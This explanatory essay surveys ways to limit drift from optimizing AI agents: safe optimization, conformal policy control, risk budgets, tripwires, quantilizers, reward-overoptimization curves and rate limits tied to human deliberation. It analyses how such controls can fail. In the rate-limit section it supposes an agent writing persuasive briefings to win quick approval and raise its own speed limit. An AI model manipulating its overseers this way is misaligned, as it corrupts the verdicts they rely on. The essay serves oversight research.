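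*h* can also be a minimum level of performance. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used such a minimum to tune the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft, starting from settings known to be safe. But Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, point out that a controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot or exceed its input limits. Their version measures performance and each safety constraint separately. In flight experiments, it tuned a controller for different speeds while respecting the constraints with high probability.

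Sui and colleagues also assume that trying a decision doesn't change the state of the world. A patient can return to the previous stimulation setting if a new one is worse, but an overseer who disapproves of a new society can't return to the old one.

### Conformal Policy Control

Prinster and colleagues avoid the selection bias described above by building the choice of how far to move into their statistical procedure. They start with a safe policy π₀ whose average loss is at most α, a tolerance that the user sets. The loss might be 1 when an action breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise. Someone then optimizes a new policy π by any method, and the procedure caps how much more likely it can make each action *a*:

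controlled policy ∝ min( π(*a*), β × π₀(*a*) )

Suppose the safe policy takes the first of two actions 1% of the time and the optimized policy takes it 50% of the time. With β at 5, the first action's probability is capped at 5%, which becomes about 9% after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The result ranges from the safe policy when β is very small to the optimized policy when β is very large.

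To choose β, the procedure takes recorded losses from past actions and gives more weight to actions that the controlled policy would take more often. It adds a worst-case allowance for the next action, then raises β from its lowest value until the estimated loss would exceed α. The expected loss of the resulting policy is at most

α + max(α, *B* − α) × *s*

where *B* is the largest possible loss and *s* is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. With α at 0.2, *B* at 1 and *s* at 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

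Every round uses the same π₀, and β can rise between rounds only if the recorded losses support it. The policy therefore can't gain extra room to drift just because someone has reset the reference.

In one experiment, an algorithm chose which data to collect from three datasets, under an artificial constraint on which records it could use. The procedure kept violations to the 20% target and sometimes improved the resulting predictions. In another, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols to score well on functions that imitate biomolecular design. Without control, over 80% of its sequences soon broke the constraints. The procedure kept violations near the chosen tolerance. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts, but they are far looser than anyone would accept for drift in the world.

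A third experiment compared the procedure with an existing optimization method that had no guaranteed limit on violations. The procedure stayed below the 40% target at all three settings tested, while the existing method exceeded it.

The guarantee covers average loss, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. It also assumes that the mix of situations the policy faces stays the same. Prinster and colleagues say a shift may require recalibration. An agent that changes the world causes such shifts itself, and the losses recorded before a change may be of little use for judging the situations after it.

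### Without a measurement of true value

Both methods need a score for how good or bad each tried action was. In an unsettled state, that score would have to come from people whose verdicts are unreliable, whether they judge a description of the change beforehand or its result afterwards.

An overseer could measure agreement instead. SafeOpt would then treat a state as safe if people, or several models of their preferences, agreed closely enough about it, and would extend the permitted area only while agreement stayed high. But SafeOpt's guarantee requires agreement to change gradually with the distance between states. A servant robot without consciousness and a conscious, willing slave might look and behave alike, yet people find the robot much easier to judge. No known measure of distance has a reliable *L* for such cases.

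Conformal Policy Control could assign a loss of 1 whenever evaluators disagree about an action's outcome. Its tolerance would then limit how often the agent produces outcomes that people can't judge. This works better for separate, reversible actions than for lasting changes, because a single action could permanently leave the world in an unsettled state.

Agreement can also be misleading, since the models may share an error and the evaluators may all have changed in the same way. An overseer can guard against changed evaluators by also requiring each step to clearly meet the original standards, although those standards may contain errors too. Where the original standards conflict, neither method can justify another step, because no available measurement would show that the step was safe.

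## Budgets and tripwires on total distance

An overseer who can't score an unfamiliar state may still be able to measure how far it is from settled ones. So they can set a limit on total distance in advance, while people's verdicts are still clear, and act when the agent reaches it. The limit can apply to displacement or to path length.

### Detours that return

A tripwire on displacement fires when the agent is too far from the start, whatever route it took. A budget on path length charges for every step and gives no refunds. In this example the agent moves along a line, and both limits are 0.5:

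| Step | Movement | Displacement | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The tripwire never fires. The budget runs out at step 3, when the agent is on its way back, so an overseer who enforced it would strand the agent at 0.4. To prevent this, the agent has to turn back before its path length and displacement add up to more than the budget. With a budget of 1, an agent that travels in a straight line has to turn back by 0.5.

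The opposite case, where only the tripwire fires, can't occur when the limits are equal, because displacement never exceeds path length. A path-length budget of 0.5 therefore also keeps displacement within 0.5.

Counting the return toward total distance makes sense when going back doesn't undo everything. An agent that closes a school and reopens it a year later restores the building and the timetable, but the pupils have still lost a year of school. Displacement measured by buildings and timetables would be zero, while path length would include both the closure and the reopening.

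Path length also accumulates measurement errors. If each reading of the agent's position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, an agent that stands still will appear to move about 0.011 per step and will use up a budget of 1 in about 89 steps. Its measured displacement will usually be wrong by only about 0.01. To calculate path length for policies, the overseer has to add the square roots of the KL divergences.

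### Dividing a budget among steps

A total limit by itself would let an agent spend everything on one large step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the total into a limit on each step:

allowance = remaining budget / remaining steps

If the agent's policy proposes an action that would exceed the allowance, a controller substitutes one that uses less of it. In the driving simulations Tomashevskiy used, the allowance limited closeness to other vehicles, and the controller reduced the allowance further when traffic was dense or changing. The average collision rate over four driving tasks was 0.0069 with the controller and 0.0822 for the same policy without it. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the budget from that of the traffic adjustment.

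With a budget of 1 and 100 steps, the first allowance is 0.01. An agent that uses none of the budget for 90 steps may then use 0.1 on the next, and one that waits until the last step may use the whole budget at once. A separate per-step limit is therefore necessary. The allowance shrinks only after a step exceeds it, although Tomashevskiy describes it as tightening when the budget runs down. An agent that keeps within its allowance leaves at least as much for each remaining step as it had before.

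A budget is harder to track when outcomes are random. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, permit an action only if the lowest expected cost from then on fits within the budget. Suppose the budget is 1, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can finish at no cost or to one where finishing costs at least 2. The expected cost is 1, so the rule permits the action. If the agent reaches the second state, it has a budget of 1 left and no permitted action. Brahmanage and Kumar conclude that subtracting each cost from the budget works only when outcomes are certain, and they track a different quantity when outcomes are random.

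*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares the remaining budget with the highest of several predictions of future cost. The default method makes actions that are predicted to exceed the budget less likely, but doesn't forbid them. An action predicted to exceed it by 1 unit keeps about 37% of its weight. The method matched or lowered the average cost of an existing method in all five benchmarks. Most violations occurred with budgets near zero, where even a small cost exceeded the limit. An agent close to a limit on drift would also have little room for prediction error.

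An overseer can budget risk instead of distance. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) limits the probability that an agent ever reaches an unsafe state, which for a re-anchoring scheme could mean an unsettled one. The agent has a task policy, which pursues reward, and a backup policy, which tries only to stay safe. Before each action, the method estimates the risk of taking that action and following the backup policy from then on. If the risk exceeds the allowance for that step, the backup policy acts instead. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk stays within a fixed limit ε if the allowances add up to no more than ε, the estimates are correct and the backup policy is safe enough from the start.

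In a run of *T* steps, the overseer can allow ε/*T* per step. A run with no planned end needs allowances that shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest 6ε/(π²*n*²) at the *n*-th step, and halving the allowance at each step would also work. The table gives each allowance as a share of the total.

| Step | Equal shares over 100 steps | Inverse squares | Halving |
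|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 61% | 50% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.61% | 0.098% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.15% | 0.000095% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.0061% | about 10⁻²⁸% |
| All later steps together | 0 | 0.60% | about 10⁻²⁸% |

With halving, the agent has about 0.1% of the total left after ten steps, and that has to last for the rest of its operation. Inverse squares shrink more slowly, but the allowances in any endless series with a finite sum must approach zero, so an agent on a path-length budget must eventually almost stop moving unless someone renews the budget. If the overseer renews it without measuring from the original start, the budget no longer limits total drift. A displacement tripwire doesn't require this slowdown, because the agent can keep working indefinitely inside the permitted region.

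Goodall and Belardinelli say equal shares are typically too conservative. An overseer could instead keep a running balance, but subtracting all future risk at every step counts the same risk repeatedly. If an agent faces a 0.1% chance of a single accident at step 1,000, for example, subtracting 0.1% at each step would use up a 1% budget in ten steps, before anything dangerous had happened. Goodall and Belardinelli subtract only the risk of failure at the current step and carry the rest forward.

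### Quantilizers and how their limits multiply

A limit can also apply to how much more likely the agent is to take an action than a trusted policy would be. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's design for such an agent, the quantilizer. It contrasts the quantilizer with an agent that tries to maximize its stock market profits without regard for whether it causes a crash.

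A quantilizer ranks the available actions by their score on the proxy. It keeps the best ones, which together have a probability *q* under the trusted distribution, and picks among them in their original proportions. With *q* at 0.1, it takes a random action from the top tenth. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so for any measure of harm that is never negative,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

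If the trusted distribution causes a crash once in a million choices, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000. This bound holds even if the crash has the highest score, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful. However, ten times the trusted distribution's harm must be acceptable.

The 2019 post *when to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that quantilization gets the highest expected score possible under a given cap on how much more likely any action may become. A quantilizer does this by raising the highest-scoring actions to the maximum probability the cap allows and dropping the rest. It also stays within ln(1/*q*) nats of the trusted distribution, or 2.3 nats when *q* is 0.1.

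The factor 1/*q* applies to a single choice. If *q* is 0.1 and an agent makes ten choices, with the harm of each depending on that choice alone, the expected total harm is still at most ten times what it would be under the trusted distribution. But if harm depends on the whole sequence, each choice can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by ten, and the combined factor can reach 10¹⁰, or ten billion. A disaster that would occur once in a trillion sequences under the trusted distribution could then occur once in a hundred.

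Drift belongs to the harder case because no single step takes the world out of the settled region. For example, if a walker's trusted distribution is a fair coin flip between left and right, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 that scores steps to the right more highly will step right every time. Each step right is only twice as likely as under the coin flip, but ten in a row have a probability of 1 instead of 1 in 1,024.

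To hold the factor for ten choices to 100, *q* must satisfy

*q*¹⁰ = 1/100, so *q* ≈ 0.63

The agent then discards only the worst 37% of actions at each choice. With a hundred choices, *q* rises to about 0.955, and the agent discards less than 5%.

A quantilizer could instead choose once among complete plans, with *q* at 0.01, which also gives a factor of 100. Suppose a plan's score is the sum of ten independent scores, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the top 1% of plans raises the expected total by about 8.4, while ten separate choices with *q* at 0.63 raise it by about 6.0. Choosing among whole plans therefore raises the expected score more under the same limit. But each plan has to specify how the agent will respond to events, and the quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over such plans, which is harder to obtain than one over single actions.

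### Where to put the tripwire

To set a number for any of these limits in language model training, researchers can look for the distance at which further optimization stops helping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the score from a gold reward model as the policy moved away from its starting point. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model and smaller proxies, as Ackermann and colleagues later did.

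They write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score, *R*, followed a different formula for each of two methods:

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d* × ( α − β × ln *d* )

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d* × ( α − β × *d* )

In best-of-*n*, the model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks one. The constants α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

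The best place to stop is where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning,

α − β × ln *d* − β = 0, so *d*\* = exp( α/β − 1 ) and *R*(*d*\*) = β × *d*\*

For best-of-*n*,

α − 2β × *d* = 0, so *d*\* = α/(2β) and *R*(*d*\*) = α²/(4β)

The curves also show how much gain is lost when a tripwire is misplaced. A policy that stops at *x* times the best distance achieves a fraction *x*(1 − ln *x*) of the maximum gain with reinforcement learning and *x*(2 − *x*) with best-of-*n*.

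| Stopping distance, relative to the best | KL divergence, relative to the best | Gain with reinforcement learning | Gain with best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

Stopping at half the best distance loses much less gold score than stopping at twice that distance, so an overseer who is unsure of the best distance should place the tripwire early. The overseer can't find the gold score's peak by watching the proxy score, because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has begun to fall.

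The best distance also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization. Picking the best of 60,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 10 nats, so a threshold suited to reinforcement learning could easily miss a search this extensive. Policy size mattered less, as the gold scores of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence.

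In these experiments, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on the training settings. The summarization experiments with resets showed that the gold score doesn't depend on distance alone.

### What later work changed

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's response to the one in the dataset. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Models commonly gain undeserved reward through the length of their responses, but correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

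Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, a policy that uses *M* comparisons and has a KL budget of *K* nats can gain at most

σ × √( 2 × min( *K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*) ) )

Here σ is the spread in true quality among responses, and *p* is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this limit but gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. If *p* is 0.001, the useful budget is about 1.1 nats with a thousand comparisons and 7.6 nats with a million. With a million comparisons, doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats.

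Aouad and colleagues tested datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* fitted the best gain only slightly better than ln *M* itself, with an *R*² of 0.992 against 0.990. Growth in proportion to *M* or its square root fitted much worse. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, so they do not show whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

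The bound assumes that someone chooses the comparisons in advance. Developers can also collect new ones as the policy moves, and Gao and colleagues extend their formula to *k* rounds with a new reward model in each:

*R*(*d*) = *d* × ( α − β × ln *d* + β × ln *k* )

In this formula *d* is a path length, the sum of the distances covered in each round. The best total is now *k* × exp(α/β − 1), so ten rounds let the policy travel ten times as far as one. The formula assumes that distances add up and that α and β stay the same across rounds, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if the rounds become too short. For drift in the world, constant α and β would mean that people judge the tenth round's states as reliably as the first's, which is unlikely once the states become unsettled.

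All these curves describe drift in a policy, and they exist because a gold model can score any response. When the world drifts, people's verdicts may become unclear before the true reward peaks, or there may be no true reward to measure. An overseer should therefore place the tripwire where verdicts are still clear, even if the agent's measured reward would keep rising past it.

### Stopping when the direction becomes doubtful

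The best stopping point may also depend on the direction in which the policy is moving. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, developed an early-stopping rule that uses the angle between the proxy reward and the true one. They treat a reward as a list of numbers, one for each state and action. A policy's expected reward is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the policy's occupancy of that state and action. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and two rewards at an angle of 0° rank all policies alike.

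A change of policy raises a reward if it points less than 90° away from that reward's direction. Steepest ascent, a method that always increases the proxy as fast as possible, moves in straight stretches. When it reaches the boundary of what any policy can achieve, it has to turn away from the proxy's direction. Suppose a stretch lies at an angle φ from the proxy, and the true reward is known to be within θ of the proxy. The stretch is then at most φ + θ from the true reward, and it is safe to continue while

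φ + θ < 90°

The true reward is guaranteed never to fall before training stops, as long as it lies within θ of the proxy. In the following example, θ is 45° and every stretch has a length of 1. The last two columns give the change in true reward if it lies 45° to one side of the proxy or the other.

| Stretch | Angle from proxy | True reward equals proxy | 45° to one side | 45° to the other side |
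|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | +1.00 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| 2 | 30° | +0.87 | +0.26 | +0.97 |
| 3 | 60° | +0.50 | −0.26 | +0.97 |

The rule stops training after the second stretch, because 60° and 45° add up to more than 90°. This avoids a loss of 0.26 in one case, but it gives up 21% of the achievable reward if the proxy was exactly right, and 37% if the true reward lies on the other side. A larger θ makes the rule stop sooner.

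Karwowski and colleagues also found that in 19.3% of their experiments, fully optimizing a proxy raised the true reward at first and then lowered it. The experiments covered gridworlds and other small artificial environments. In the other runs, there was no such decline to prevent, so early stopping could only have lost reward. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the environments and rewards, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

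For drift in the world, the obstacle is finding the angle θ. It depends on the rewards in every state that a policy could reach, including unsettled ones. Two rewards can agree on all familiar states and still be far apart, so evidence from those states can't rule out a large angle. If unsettled states have no true reward, as Steiner argues, the angle doesn't exist.

### What happens when the tripwire fires

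An agent acting in the world may have no safe way to stop, let alone roll back its changes. Goodall and Belardinelli give the examples of a car that is too close to an obstacle to brake in time and a submarine that fails to surface before its oxygen runs out. Both may look safe for a while after disaster has become unavoidable. Brahmanage and Kumar call a state unrecoverable if no later actions can prevent an eventual violation.

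The margin for movement between checks must therefore also cover movement during the time it takes to stop. If handing the work over takes 30 steps of up to 0.01 each, the threshold must be a further 0.30 lower.

An overseer also has to prepare the response in advance. Tomashevskiy proves that every action stays within its allowance, but the proof assumes that a fallback action within that allowance always exists. When the strict version of the method by Kwon and colleagues finds no action within the budget, it takes the action predicted to exceed the budget by the least, so the agent keeps acting after its limit has run out.

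Halting can itself cause harm when other people depend on the agent. If an agent has taken over the pumps for half a city's water supply when its tripwire fires, halting leaves the pumps with no controller, and the loss of water may change the city more than the agent's next hundred actions would have. Restoring the old system is safer only if the staff who ran it are still available. They may have left since the agent started, so a fallback that people tested at the beginning can stop working without any sign in the measured displacement.

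Goodall and Belardinelli check before each action that the backup policy would still be safe afterwards. At the waterworks, a similar check would prevent the agent from taking over another pump, however small the displacement, if the remaining staff could not then run the system without the agent.

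## Rate limits tied to the speed of human deliberation

A tripwire stops an agent at the edge of the settled region but provides no rule for letting it go further. A rate limit lets the agent change the world further, but only as fast as people work out what they think of the changes. People deliberate about the situations just beyond the edge, and the overseer extends the settled region when people reach a considered verdict on some of them. The reference therefore moves in response to these verdicts, not on a timetable or through the agent's own actions. A clear rejection also settles a question, but the agent must then stay away from that situation.

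### The gap between change and settlement

Suppose the world changes by *c* units a year, people's verdicts extend the settled region by *s* units a year in the same direction, and the world starts *m* units inside the edge. After *t* years the remaining margin is

*m* − ( *c* − *s* ) × *t*

If the rate of change *c* is greater than the rate of settlement *s*, the margin *m* runs out after *m*/(*c* − *s*) years. For example, if change proceeds at 3 units per year, settlement at 1 unit per year, and the margin is 10 units, the world leaves settled territory in five years.

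| Change per year | Settlement per year | Starting margin | Years until the world leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Never |

In this example, halving the rate of change quadruples the time available, while doubling the margin or the rate of settlement only doubles it. A larger margin helps even less when change accelerates. If change starts at 1 unit a year and its rate doubles every year, a margin of 10 lasts about 3.4 years and a margin of 100 lasts about 6.2 years.

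Delay matters as well as speed. If people start on a question only when the situation arises, and need 15 years to answer it, then even at 1 unit a year the world will have moved 15 units before the first verdict, which is more than the whole margin. Starting earlier helps only with situations that people can foresee.

In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a similar gap, with humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom. Neither version gives a unit for measuring both sides of the gap. The best available evidence on *s* comes from cases where people had to judge a growing amount of work, or where someone recorded how long a verdict took.

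### How fast people reach verdicts

Software companies keep unusually good records of human judgment under pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

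Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start of this period, there were 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from about 61 to 245.

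Most of the increase from 39 to 65 came from having more reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. In the model's terms, change tripled and settlement grew by about two thirds.

This had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was keen on AI and did not cap spending on AI tools.

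Data on code review show the same strain. Among the pull requests that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed, people reviewed about 80% of those with no detected AI use, and that rate held steady from early 2024 to mid-2026. The rate for pull requests with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For the accounts that submitted the most, it fell from about 50% to below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a trace.

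Code reviewers have an easier task than people who must judge an unsettled state, because they can run tests and mostly agree on what working code should do. People take longer to judge moral questions. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 members of the public and a chair spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Voters repealed the ban in a referendum in May 2018, about 18 months after the assembly took up the subject. Even this was quick only because Irish voters had been arguing about the ban since they put it into the constitution in 1983.

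National opinion can take decades to shift. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, an average of about 1.6 percentage points a year. Part of the rise came from younger people replacing older ones, and faster discussion can't speed up that replacement. Marriage was also already a familiar institution, so this question was much closer to settled territory than one about lossy uploads.

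These times are delays and don't limit how many questions people can consider at once. A country could hold a hundred assemblies in the same year and settle more questions, but no single assembly would finish sooner. For a shift in opinion across the whole public, the same people must also divide their attention among all the other questions.

People have barely begun to deliberate on some questions. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the moral philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that many companies are trying to build AI as capable as humans, and said he had no idea what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

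### Why agreement is not enough

Agreement alone does not show that a question is settled, though an overseer who has to decide will be tempted to count it because it is easy to measure. The reviewers at the software company agreed when they approved changes without comment, but their approvals did not show whether they had understood the changes. People can also agree because they are tired of a dispute, or because the AI system has changed their standards.

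More time to deliberate doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes. Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that humans are bad at philosophy, overestimate how good they are at it, and are easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible arguments. People who share these flaws could deliberate for years and still agree on a mistake. Dai therefore wants a long process that corrects the flaws, but warns that it may fail.

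One commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that the order in which people learn things affects how they understand what they learn later, so slightly different ways of reflecting could lead to bitterly opposed conclusions. An overseer could test for this by having two assemblies study the same question separately, each hearing different speakers and seeing the evidence in a different order. If each assembly is unanimous but their verdicts conflict, the question is still unsettled, because the answer depended on the procedure. Matching verdicts would be better evidence, though a shared culture could have misled both groups.

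Another commenter doubts that deliberation uncovers values that people already have. On this view, which resembles Steiner's, people in very unfamiliar circumstances construct their values by choosing how to extend the old ones. If so, an AI system can't save them time by looking up the answer, because no answer exists until they choose.

### The long reflection

The slowest rate limit is the long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it does anything drastic and irreversible. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's plan, in which the reflection comes after humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and before it sets out to achieve its potential. In the *William MacAskill* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, MacAskill suggested that people might spend tens of thousands of years debating before taking steps such as spreading to the stars.

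Ord discussed the idea with Dai in the comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He thought that thousands of years would be ideal and that humanity could take up to millions of years before it began to lose an appreciable part of its future. He was optimistic because of the moral progress of the last three thousand years, when often only a few people were free to think about such things. He also expected the reflection to come before superintelligent AI, with help from narrower tools such as theorem provers.

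Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that within a few decades, many small, ordinary choices add up to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only guarded against a few specific disasters. People might also grow so used to a static world that they never ended the reflection.

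Ord calls this a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill has proposed a ban on all new technology and choices. They would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, until people could show the risk was low, find a safer version, or establish that the risk was unavoidable.

This answers the charge that the long reflection would stop all change. But it puts no limit on ordinary change, which Hanson assumes is enough to carry a society far from where it started. If he is right, a reflection that blocks only the largest steps has the same weakness as a step limit. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the dispute to a difference in values, because Hanson does not want to steer the future by present human standards. Even if that explains his attitude to drift, his point that small changes accumulate still applies for people who do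 want to steer by those standards.

Dai and Ord disagree about when humanity would be safe enough to take its time. Ord would deal with the urgent dangers first and then reflect. He expects any traps during the reflection to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until most of the correction is complete, because people might go astray early on or overconfidently declare the process finished. A rate limit wouldn't protect against such overconfidence, since it would allow faster change as soon as people declared a question settled.

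### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, hopes to protect deliberation without slowing everything else to the same pace. Competition in business, politics or war pushes people to adopt whatever ideas and AI systems help them win. Two rivals could agree to stop competing while they worked out what they wanted, but Christiano considers this a lot to ask, because they would have to give up even economic growth that might later put one of them ahead.

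Alice and Bob could instead hand the competition over to AI systems that keep the two of them safe and gather resources for them. Alice and Bob would then deliberate at their own speed and direct those resources once they knew what they wanted. In the model, this limits change in people's surroundings rather than change in the world. Settlement could keep up with change inside a sheltered community even if the economy outside changed a thousand times faster.

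The arrangement depends on AI systems faithfully serving the people who rely on them, and on outside changes leaving the important choices open. If the systems created a race of willing slaves to win the competition, Alice and Bob would finish deliberating too late to decide whether such beings should be created, though they could still decide what to do next.

Christiano also doubts that anyone can completely separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but talking gives each a chance to manipulate the other and a reason to become smarter faster. If they deliberate apart for a long time, they may find it hard to trust each other when they meet again. Competition also eliminates some bad reasoning, so a community sheltered from it could keep its mistakes for longer.

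### When AI helps people deliberate

Years before the 2026 essay, Dai worried that even AI systems that sincerely try to help could put people in situations their values can't handle. Such systems might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. While trying to find out what people want, they might also discover irresistible options, or arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Another researcher replied that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one in which humans evolved. Dai granted that it might reach correct judgments given enough time and friendly discussion, but expected it to fail often in the short and medium run. This exchange supports a rate limit, because both sides trust careful reasoning more than quick reactions.

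AI could raise the limit by speeding up careful reasoning, for example by summarizing evidence, translating between groups or finding objections that nobody had raised. But AI also speeds up change. If it doubles both rates in the original example, the gap between them grows from 2 units a year to 4, and the margin of 10 lasts two and a half years instead of five. To close the original gap, AI would have to triple the rate of settlement without raising the rate of change.

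Whether settlement keeps pace with change also depends on whose verdicts count as settlement. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests also grew 3.1-fold, so for every 19 automated reviews at the start there were about 260 at the end. Settlement far outpaced change if these reviews count, but fell behind if only written human comments do.

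The conflict of interest is sharpest when the system being limited also helps set the limit. Suppose an agent is allowed to act faster as people settle more questions, and the same agent writes their briefings. If its training rewards completed work, it could learn to write briefings that produce quick agreement, whether or not they help people understand the questions. The agent's speed limit would then depend on how persuasive it was.

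An overseer can reduce this risk by using a separate assistant that gains nothing from speed, and by giving a random sample of questions to people without AI help. If assisted groups agree within a week, while unassisted groups take six months and reach a different verdict, the assistance has changed the answer as well as the pace. The comparison doesn't show which verdict is better, and it takes as long as the unassisted groups need. If the verdicts match on many questions, the overseer has some reason to trust assisted verdicts on similar questions, but less reason to trust them on a new kind of situation.

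Relying on a few AI systems could also make people's errors more alike. The commenter who raised the issue of the order of learning thinks moral progress comes largely from a network of people with different blind spots, and worries that a few prolific AI systems would come to dominate that network. If millions of people consult the same assistant, their agreement may be little better as evidence than agreement among near-copies of one preference model.

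Dai points out that an assistant that tries hard not to influence anyone may not know how to ask for guidance without affecting the answer. It may be so cautious that it is paralysed or settles for poor choices that seem safe, but with less caution it may distort the values it is trying to learn. Ord's narrower tools avoid some of this difficulty, since a theorem prover can check an argument without recommending a way of life. They speed up only the parts of deliberation that people can make precise.

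### Who controls the pace

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. An open letter that year, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for pacing AI development. Such measures would limit how quickly developers build more capable AI, but they would not limit how quickly AI changes the world. Change could keep accelerating after AI progress slowed, as more organizations adopted existing systems. Slower development would still give people more time to consider what the next systems might do.

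Any limit on change in the world also needs people with enough influence to enforce it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this influence could fade even without a sudden jump in AI capability or a coordinated attempt to seize power. People influence economies, states and cultures partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, for example, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. If AI replaces most of their labour, strikes lose their force and consumers have less money to influence what companies produce.

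A firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to competitors that give their AI systems more authority. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing the rules. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

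In the gap model, such a loss could go unnoticed. Suppose people with full influence can hold change to 1 unit a year, which matches the rate of settlement, and without that influence change would run at 3 units a year. If their influence declines evenly to nothing over ten years, the excess change uses up a margin of 10 units just as the last of the influence disappears. After five years, half the influence is gone, but only a quarter of the margin has been used. An overseer who watches only displacement would see the problem late, when people had much less power to correct it.

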